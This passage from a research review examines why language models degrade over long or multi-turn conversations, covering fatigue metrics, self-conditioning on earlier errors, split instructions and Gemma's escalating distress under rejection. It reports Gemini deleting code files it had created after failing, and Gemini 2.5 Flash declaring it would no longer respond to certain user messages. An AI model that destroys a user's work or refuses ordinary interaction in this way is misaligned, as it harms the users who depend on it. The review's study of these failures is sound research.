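The researchers convert each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. The attention penalty, a, is 1 minus the share of attention on the prompt. The drift penalty, d, rises with distance up to a cap. The entropy penalty, e, is zero while entropy stays between 3.8 and 5.0, and rises on either side. The Fatigue Index is a weighted sum:

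FI = 0.40a + 0.35e + 0.25d

For example, if the prompt gets 10% of the attention, a is 0.9. If entropy has fallen to 1.9, half the lower limit, e is 0.5. If drift is at half its cap, d is also 0.5. Together, these three values give an index of 0.66.

The main tests used 27,405 answers from OPT-2.7B, a 2022 Meta model with 2.7 billion parameters. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens of an answer, then more slowly. It correlated strongly with how much the model repeated itself, at 0.82 to 0.86 across three sets of questions. When the index was measured over only the first 20 tokens, the correlation was about 0.4, so it is better at detecting repetition already under way than at predicting it early. Given one highly repetitive answer and one other, the index ranked the repetitive one higher about 98% of the time. Entropy alone did so 95% of the time, so the other signals added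 little. Attention has the largest weight in the index, but alone it ranked the repetitive answer higher only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Part of the index's success also comes from how it is defined, since it includes entropy, which tends to be low in repetitive text.

Marwah and colleagues then compared entropy and drift in nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Drift showed no clear trend with size. Below 3 billion parameters, models with post-training reached low entropy sooner than base models, but at 7 billion, base models reached it sooner. At 13 billion, Llama 2 Chat, from 2023, ended up giving stock refusals. The average entropy of all nine models was below the index's healthy range, which suggests that the range doesn't suit all of them.

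In *Chatsparent*, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) set the healthy range for entropy at 1.5 to 3.0 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, so a value of 2.5 counts as healthy there but unhealthy in the other paper. They also tried putting the original prompt back into the context when attention to it fell too low. On a single test question, this lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.32, which doesn't establish that the answers improved.

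Both papers limited answers to 120 tokens, or about 90 words, so the "fatigue" they measure develops within one short reply. This is far from the decline that users notice after hours of chatting. The index also doesn't show by itself why a model drifts. Longer filler reduced attention to the prompt, and storing the model's numbers less precisely, with the same prompts, made entropy fall further. Either change can raise the index, so identifying the cause requires experiments that alter one thing at a time.

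## A running-sum test that separates length from earlier mistakes

A long session usually contains more text and more of the model's own mistakes than a short one, so either could explain a decline late in the session. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues varied the two separately. They gave models a task with very easy steps, rewrote the models' earlier answers, and measured how accuracy on later steps changed.

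### The task

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the main version, the user then sends one word per turn, and the model adds that word's value to a running total and replies with only the new total. The task supplies all the facts the model needs and requires no planning, so it measures only how reliably the model carries out steps it can already do.

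The table shows three turns with values from the researchers' sample prompt, next to an invented run with one mistake.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Invented run | Score for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | right |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | wrong |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | right |

The answer at turn 3 is not the true total, but it counts as right for that turn because 67 − 64 is 3. Turn accuracy therefore measures only new mistakes, not old ones that the model carries forward. Task accuracy is stricter because it is the share of runs with no mistakes so far.

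Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers the user supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

### What a constant error rate would predict

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is then pᵗ. The horizon, H, is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate, s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

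H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693 steps. The second model can work about ten times as long as the first, although its accuracy on single steps is less than one percentage point higher. The "illusion" in the paper's title refers to how small this improvement looks on a single-step test.

The formula assumes that a mistake is equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues found instead that turn accuracy fell as runs went on, which a constant p cannot produce. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A minority of the mistakes were only in the format of the answer.

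Scoring every turn matters because most data on long tasks record only whether the whole task succeeded. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the constant-rate model to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026, Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on, whereas the failure rate rose in the running-sum test.

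*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish that the risk of failure at each step falls as a task goes on. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10% risk, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 50 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average is about 1.1%, although no task has become safer. The running-sum test avoids this problem because the words at turn 80 are no harder than those at turn 1.

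### Rewriting the history

To find out why turn accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history had the same number of turns and almost the same number of tokens in every condition.

If every earlier answer is correct, the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate, so any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 is due to length. Self-conditioning is the cause if accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong earlier answers rises.

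The smaller models showed both effects. Even with a fully correct history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This loss shrank as model size grew, and it almost disappeared in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion parameters. But each turn adds only a word and a number, so 100 turns make a fairly short text. The result doesn't show that these models would stay as accurate over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

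Self-conditioning persisted in the three large models, which also became less accurate at turn 100 as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Sinha and colleagues report that it grew with model size. OpenAI found something similar in its 2021 Codex experiment, where buggy examples made a bigger difference to the performance of larger models.

It seems unlikely that the models noticed the false totals and tried to restore the true one, a correction this scoring might count as a mistake. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six values in a single turn, so they could hardly have added a hundred.

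### Thinking, forgetting and checking

Qwen3 models can also write out reasoning before they answer, which their developers call thinking. With thinking enabled, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, may have weakened its tendency to continue whatever text comes before. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handles each turn more independently. To support the second explanation, they read the models' reasoning and saw no references to earlier answers.

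Another of their tests leaves both explanations open. Gemma 3 models told to reason step by step still made more mistakes after a history containing mistakes. But Gemma differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in two ways. It had not had the same training to think at every turn, and its earlier reasoning stayed in the history. The researchers kept that reasoning because without it Gemma stopped reasoning after a few turns despite the instruction, apparently copying its earlier answers, which then showed no reasoning. If Qwen3 was protected because its old reasoning was removed, assistants that keep theirs, as recent Claude Opus models do by default, might be less well protected.

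Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total contains everything needed for the next step, whereas the latest turns of a conversation rarely do. Like a context reset, removing older turns doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took the same approach much further. It broke the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, just over a million in total. A separate model call handled each move, with a vote among repeated answers to catch errors, and the system finished without a mistake. The error rate must be below one in 1.4 million to have even a 50% chance of a million correct steps, according to the horizon formula. Voting gave Sinha and colleagues only a marginal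 gain on the running sum, perhaps because every vote came from a model reading the same flawed history.

Asking models to check themselves worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told them to verify the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

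### What the model imitates

Self-conditioning fits the definition of imitated decline. The large models could do the sum at turn 100, since they did it almost perfectly after a correct history. The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled could do it even after an entirely wrong history.

But nothing in the test suggests a tired or frustrated person. The user never complains, no one mentions the time, and the replies are bare numbers. The model seems to continue its own record, much as someone predicting the next line of a worksheet full of wrong answers would expect another one. Sinha and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that larger models' personalities shift more over a conversation, and suggest that here the drift is "toward a personality that makes errors". People usually get better at a repeated task, as the students in the tangram experiment did, so the model isn't copying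 the normal human response to practice either.

The personality explanation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Sinha and colleagues also compare self-conditioning with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals contains dozens of bad examples, and a model might learn from them that the answer needn't equal the sum. It would then be imitating a faulty rule without taking on a careless personality. Either would lower accuracy at turn 100, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

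Users may also find this kind of decline hard to notice. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, track budgets and stock over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, while the logical coherence of the replies fell far less. Replacing the history with a correct summary kept accuracy more than 50 points higher. The summary shortened the text, removed the earlier replies and supplied the right figures all at once, so Şenol treats it as a remedy rather than evidence about the cause.

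### Does it hold outside the running sum?

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task is artificial. It has one right answer per turn and one correct plan, whereas a real project usually allows several. Doing well on the task also doesn't guarantee success on real work. To look for self-conditioning elsewhere, they read records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) looked like self-conditioning.

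These figures are weak evidence, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it is stuck on something too hard. Mistakes can also lengthen a session. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a controlled experiment in ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B. They paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and added up to three turns to the history, keeping the simulated house and the number of actions left the same. The added turns were either failed actions with their error messages or neutral text with the same number of tokens. Three failed turns lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 to 5.9 for three neutral turns.

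Across all comparisons, earlier failures lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. Earlier mistakes therefore harm an agent beyond the effect of added length, but with three added turns, neutral text accounted for about two thirds of the loss. The gap was far larger in unedited runs, where Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without errors and 6.7% of those where errors filled at least two fifths of the history. Much of that gap probably comes from difficult tasks, which cause both errors and failure.

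One wrong entry need not lead to new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, number the records in a ledger. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in the history to be 10 too high, the model went on counting from the false number in all 20 runs. Those later steps would count as correct under Sinha's measure of turn accuracy. A reminder of the true count before each message restored the right numbers within two steps. Adding one is much easier than looking up a value and adding it to a total, which may be why the error persisted without causing new ones.

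*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the finding that thinking cures self-conditioning. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions to each. One task was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. On a selection of harder puzzles, Qwen3-32B solved 78% with no earlier attempt in its context, 43% after one wrong attempt and 25% after two. Correct attempts generally improved results, so the extra text was not the main cause of the decline. Models still did worse when told that the attempt was wrong, and their new answers still resembled the wrong one in structure.

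The two findings are compatible. The thinking models in the running-sum test apparently ignored their old answers, while Cheng and colleagues' main prompt told models to verify each attempt before solving the problem. A wrong attempt at the same problem also contains specific steps a model can follow, unlike a wrong total from an earlier turn. Thinking may therefore protect a model only while it has no reason to revisit the mistake. Stronger models' scores fell much less, by at most about six points for GPT-5 and at most four for Gemini 3 Pro on any of four sets of competition maths problems.

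Newer models may also make fewer mistakes to begin with, which leaves fewer errors for self-conditioning to compound. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last. It returned the correct result in more than half of completed runs. Under the constant-rate formula, that requires per-call accuracy above 99.6%.

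Mistakes are harder to fix by correcting the history when they have effects outside the transcript. In the running-sum test, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the answer removes the mistake entirely. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined 319 cases in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the study measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries they got right.

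A truthful note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The false record may have led the models to treat that entry as finished, but the note also differed from the rewritten history in other ways, such as coming from the user.

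## Instructions given piece by piece, and a model's reliance on its own replies

In the running-sum test, the user supplied everything the model needed at each step, but people using real chatbots often leave something out of the first message. The model fills the gap with a guess, which is already in the chat history when the missing detail arrives. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that this sequence lowered the scores of all 15 models they tested, mostly in chats of under 8,000 tokens. A revised version, presented under the same title at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), won a best paper award, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

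### Splitting an instruction

The researchers took instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces that together contain the same information. In one original, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user mentions his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours.

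GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it chose the piece of the instruction that best fitted the conversation and sent a lightly reworded version, so a model that asked a good question could get the answer. The model under test was not told that the instruction would arrive in pieces. The chat ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, and its score was that of its best answer. This scoring favours the split chats, where a model can try several times.

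The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Each model attempted about 600 instructions ten times in each condition, which made more than 200,000 simulated chats. In the control condition, the model received all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

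| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Document summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, scores in the control averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction, so cutting up and rewording the instructions lost little information. When the pieces came one per turn, scores fell by an average of 39%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as large a share of their scores as Llama 3.1 8B. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

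### Aptitude and unreliability

A 39% drop could mean a model can no longer do some of the tasks, or does them less consistently. Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction to distinguish the two. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model achieves when a run goes well, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

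Suppose a model writes the same summary ten times from a full instruction and scores 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100 and 100. The average is 90. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, which is 100. Unreliability is the gap between that and the 10th percentile, which is 80, so it is 20. When the model gets the instruction in pieces, it scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. The average is 60, aptitude is 90 and unreliability is 70. The best summaries are almost as good as before, but a user who gets only one has a fair chance of a bad one.

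The real results had a similar shape. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

Aptitude is a generous measure on the four tasks with answers that are simply right or wrong, because two correct answers in ten runs are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100. A model that used to solve a problem nine times in ten and now solves it twice in ten would lose no aptitude. The small average loss therefore shows only that the models could still sometimes reach the right answer, not that their ability was nearly intact.

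### Why length and fatigue explain little of it

The control doesn't fully account for length, because a split chat also contains the model's replies. But the chats were short, and repeated runs of the same instruction often produced very different results even though the user gave the same information each time.

A seventh task gives better evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence documents from German, receiving two sentences per turn and translating everything so far each time. Their scores did not fall, and GPT-4o scored 40.9, compared with 35.9 when it had the whole document at once. These chats also filled with the models' own text, but a new pair of sentences doesn't make the earlier translations wrong, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The scoring method compares wording with a reference translation, so it could have missed some inconsistencies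 between sentences.

The researchers also took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and grouped the pieces into fewer, larger messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two messages and 71 with eight. More than half of the increase came with the second message. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of messages makes little difference once there are at least two, but GPT-4o's unreliability still rose by 22 points between two messages and eight.

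An imitation of human fatigue is unlikely to begin as early as the second message. The simulated user rarely objected to anything, so the model had no quarrel to continue. Fatigue would also tend to make answers shorter, but on the four tasks where the researchers measured length, the last answers in split chats were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message.

### Early guesses that stay in the history

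Much of the loss seems to come from answering too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, chats where the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since some problems may both be harder and invite early guesses. But even correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions came in pieces than when they came all at once, which suggests the models kept adding to early drafts when they should have started again.

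In another test, the user ended the split chat with a message that repeated every piece. The model then had the same complete list as in the control, but with the earlier exchange above it. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without the repetition, 76.6 with it and 90.9 in the control. Nearly half of the loss remained after the repetition, so the earlier exchange itself lowered the score. The extra length could account for part of that remaining loss, but probably not much in chats this short.

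Making the models less random did not solve the problem. At temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next token, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points on full instructions but stayed at about 30 in split chats. One different word in an early reply can lead to a different guess, and later replies build on that guess. Warning the models at the start that the instruction would probably be incomplete and arrive over several turns raised scores by only about 1%.

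### Newer models and the question of intent

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, from February 2026, reported Laban's results for newer models, including GPT-5.2. The average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new drop as relative to the single-message control, and the old figure on that basis would be about 36%. The headline also attributes the drop to chatting for too long, although the same test had already produced a large drop after two turns.

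In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger drops on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The researchers gave the models the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing sequence cannot explain the loss.

They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. In simplified form, their analysis is:

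P(correct reply) = P(right reading of the request) × P(correct reply given that reading)

If a model correctly interprets 60% of requests and solves 95% of those, it scores 57%, although its skill at the task hasn't changed. On this account, the model responds to an incomplete request by guessing what a typical user would want. The user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, and the model treats the lack of objection as approval.

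People often take silence to mean they were understood, since speakers usually correct misunderstandings quickly. The simulated users broke this convention by adding details without correcting the model's wrong guesses. A model that learned the convention from human text could go wrong by following it, without imitating a tired or annoyed person.

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues used a separate model call to rewrite the chat as one complete request, and gave the assistant only the rewritten version. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory tool that stored and retrieved facts from the chat raised GPT-4o-mini's score to only 56.5%, so forgetting the user's details was a small part of the problem. But the rewriting rules, which a model derived from examples of failed chats, included an instruction to ignore the assistant's replies.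 The rewrite both clarified the request and removed the assistant's earlier guesses, and either change could have raised the scores.

The equation also assumes that earlier text stops mattering once the model has understood the request. In the running-sum test, the request was always clear, yet wrong answers in the history made new mistakes more likely.

The same paper also makes a stronger claim, that better training alone cannot close the gap because the user's messages lack the necessary information. That doesn't fit these chats, where the model has every piece by the last turn and the control shows that the pieces are sufficient. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also provides evidence against it. The researchers trained five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to hold back while information was missing and then to answer the last message as they would have answered the whole instruction. The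 training used only the models' own answers, and it closed most of the gap. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because each task had only about 100 test instructions. Still, the training drew on what the models could already do, so they were capable of these tasks before it, by the definition of capability that OpenAI used for Codex.

### Leaving out the model's replies

If a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse, it might do better without them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. They gave three small open models and GPT-5.2 several versions of the conversation history and had them answer users' messages. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one based on the full history. Its judgements matched those of human annotators at least 90% of the time.

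| What the model could see besides the current message | Answers compared with full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Latest exchange only | Often about as good |
| User's messages only | Somewhat lower quality, about equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

In the main comparison, the replies in the history came from the chatbots people had originally used. When the researchers instead let each model build up a history of its own replies, the model often did about as well without those replies as with them.

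One reason is that real chats depend less on earlier messages than split instructions do. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of users' later messages make sense on their own. Many others refer only to something the user said, or give enough detail for the model to answer without its earlier replies. One user, for example, answered a proposed storage design with a list of exact requirements. The model needs its earlier replies when the user refers to something in them, as when another user asked for references and then wrote that the second one didn't work.

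Old replies can also pass errors, fabrications and habits of style on to later ones, which the researchers call context pollution. In one case, a user asked for code to group data with one method, then later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that suited only the old method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. In another case, the model invented a fact about a novel and repeated it in later turns.

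Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for such problems and flagged 14.3% of them. Of the 150 conversations, 39.3% contained at least one flagged reply. In the most common type, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier assumption or task despite a new instruction. It reused unsuitable code in another 30 replies and repeated a false fact in 27.

The researchers then replaced all the earlier replies in these 96 cases with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or code. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Haiku flagged none of the new replies. This is good evidence that the specific errors came from the old replies and had little to do with length. But it doesn't show that the new answers were better overall, since a model cannot repeat a false fact that is no longer in its history. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the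 original history.

Accuracy, a more direct measure, partly recovered when the researchers removed the models' replies from Laban's split maths problems. In some of the recovered cases, the model had earlier invented a detail that led to a wrong answer, or had decided that the problem was impossible.

### Websites built over ten turns

Length may matter more in coding, where histories grow much faster. In *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 20 models built websites in response to ten requests, with histories that could exceed 100,000 tokens. The requests were detailed, so the models had less to guess than in Laban's chats. An automated agent then tried out the finished sites to check whether each feature worked.

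Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, passed 77.5% of the checks when it received all the requests in one message, but 45.5% when they came over ten turns. GPT-4o did better with the requests spread over ten turns, improving from 51.4% to 56.0%, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 57.2% to 75.0%. Dividing the work into steps apparently helped these two models more than the longer history hurt them.

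Claude did well on new features early in the chat and much worse on those in later turns, a pattern that a length effect would produce. To try to shrink the context, the researchers lowered the limit on each output from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens on 12 of the 100 dialogues. This raised Claude's pass rate from 42.0% to 47.8%, still far below the 76.1% it reached on those dialogues with a single message.

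That is about a sixth of the gap, but the test was crude. The lower limit cut 88% of the outputs short, which probably damaged some of the code. Ten outputs of up to 10,000 tokens also still make a long history, so length could account for more than a sixth of Claude's loss.

Models also broke features that had worked earlier. Wu and colleagues measured this with a forgetting rate, which compares how many checks the features passed when first built with how many they passed on the final site. The rate was 21.4% for GPT-4o, 22.8% for Claude and 4.5% for Gemini. Models often rewrote a section to add one button and lost the buttons already there.

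When the researchers repeated all the earlier instructions, GPT-4o's rate fell to 6.3%. It fell to 0.4% when an agent checked each new version of the site against every earlier instruction and GPT-4o rewrote the code using the results. GPT-4o could evidently preserve the old features, but it often didn't without a reminder or a list of what it had broken.

### How much of everyday decline this could explain

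People's first messages are often incomplete. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people with a complete instruction to pass on to a chatbot gave all of it only 34% of the time. A model can therefore go wrong in this way in many ordinary chats, without running out of capacity or imitating a human decline.

How often this happens is less clear. The 33% drop for newer models comes from tasks where nearly every piece of the instructions matters, while more than a third of later messages in real chats make sense on their own. The typical loss in everyday use is therefore probably smaller, although Laban suspects that users who change their minds would make it larger. The closest direct estimate is that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies showed context pollution. That estimate depends on an automated judge and doesn't measure how much each problem lowered the reply's quality.

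That figure also doesn't show whether the problem grows over a chat. A model can do worse at the second turn without getting steadily worse after it. But each further turn is another chance for a wrong guess, and GPT-4o became less reliable as the number of messages rose from two to eight.

When a user keeps refining one request over a few thousand tokens, the model's early guesses are a more likely cause of decline than length or imitated fatigue. They can explain why answers miss a requirement, repeat an old error or grow cluttered, but not why a model would sound irritated or try to end the conversation.

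## Gemma and Gemini under repeated rejection

In August 2025, screenshots circulated of a coding session in which Google's Gemini kept failing to fix a bug. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and all possible and impossible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025). Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling* (2025) reported a similar case from that June, in which Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created.

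Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, replied on 7 August that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working on a fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said updates had gone out in the meantime, according to Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* (2025).

A loop could explain the 86 repetitions, because a model that has just written the same sentence several times is very likely to write it again. A loop doesn't explain why the sentence was an insult. Screenshots also can't show whether the trigger was the length of the session, the failed attempts or the user's messages.

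### The experiment

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) produced similar behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave nine models a task and rejected every answer. The conversations ran for three to eight turns, and each model produced 4,000 responses.

Most of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model had to reach 156 using 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way, and it was told in the prompt that a solution existed. Other conversations began with real requests from the WildChat collection, or with simple questions such as the capital of France, where the user rejected even correct answers. Most rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." In one set of puzzles, the rejections were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

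Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative expression in each response and scored it from 0 to 10. A plain apology for repeated failure scored 1 or 2, strong negative emotion started at 5, and 9 or 10 meant extreme distress, often with incoherent text. Only openly frustrated or distressed language counted, not long effort or repeated attempts.

To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate 260 of the responses again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.79, and 78% of the paired scores were within one point. Some individual scores still look wrong. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, received a 5 apparently because an answer about fonts contained the phrase "unbearable text mode". Such errors would make a calm model look more distressed, so they cannot explain why Gemma stood out.

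Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn of the eight-turn puzzles to 5.5 on the last. By then, over 70% of its runs scored 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3-32B. On the WildChat requests, no model reached 5 before the third turn.

At a score of 6, Gemma wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". At 10, it produced broken sentences and rows of crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself harshly, but stayed coherent. In one conversation it wrote that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". The escalation over several turns resembles how people escalate after failed repair, except that Gemma mostly blamed itself, while people in recorded arguments blamed each other.

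### What drives the rise

The researchers then changed parts of the conversation to find out what raised Gemma's score. The table shows the results for the puzzles.

| What Gemma saw | Average frustration score | Responses scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | 1.5 at turn 1, 5.5 at turn 8 | Over 70% at turn 8 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" in place of each rejection | About 1.7 throughout | Almost none |
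| Rejections, with its earlier replies hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
| The whole history pasted into one user message | 5.7 at turn 8 | 77% at turn 8 |

When "Continue" replaced the rejections, the conversation still grew and Gemma still hadn't solved the puzzle, but its distress score did not rise. So neither the number of turns nor the lack of a solution was enough to cause the distress.

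When the researchers hid Gemma's earlier replies, its score rose much less. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the tone of earlier replies carries over rather than their errors. But hiding the replies also shortened the history and removed the failed attempts, so removing the emotional language may not explain the whole difference.

The conversations had few turns, which makes length an unlikely explanation, but one three-turn puzzle conversation still ran to about 12,000 tokens, and models of Gemma's generation can lose accuracy at that length. The "Continue" condition is better evidence against length than the number of turns, but Soligo and colleagues don't report whether Gemma's replies in that condition were as long as its replies to rejections.

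*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a better follow-up test with Gemma 3 27B, which compared conversations that contained rejections with controls that kept the same task and turn structure. After four rejections of ordinary requests, the average frustration score was 4.58, compared with 0.33 in the controls. After seven rejections on impossible puzzles, it was 5.83, compared with 3.08 in the controls. The higher control score on the puzzles suggests that a hopeless task can produce some frustrated language even without rejection.

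Every conversation then ended with an unrelated question about a refrigerator. Frustration in the reply fell to near zero, even though the history was longer than ever and still contained all the rejections. If the length of the text had caused the distress, one more message should not have removed it. A change of subject, however, is a natural place for an imitated argument to stop. But Gemma's answers to a questionnaire afterwards still showed more negative feeling.

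### Base models and post-trained models

Soligo and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 32B to find out where the distress came from. They used prefills so that every model continued from the same opening.

The researchers took the openings of 20 of Gemma's highly frustrated replies, half from puzzles and half from text questions. They cut each puzzle reply at two points to make two versions, one ending after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, and the other ending where the first emotional expression appeared. For the text questions, they used only the second cut. Claude paraphrased each opening to reduce the influence of Gemma's style. Each model then wrote 50 continuations of each opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

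The three base models behaved broadly alike. None averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles. On the text questions, averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and the share of high-frustration continuations was 5% for Qwen, 8% for Gemma and 14% for OLMo.

Qwen and OLMo expressed less frustration after post-training, while Gemma expressed more. Of the post-trained Gemma's continuations from the neutral puzzle openings, 6% scored 5 or more for frustration, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

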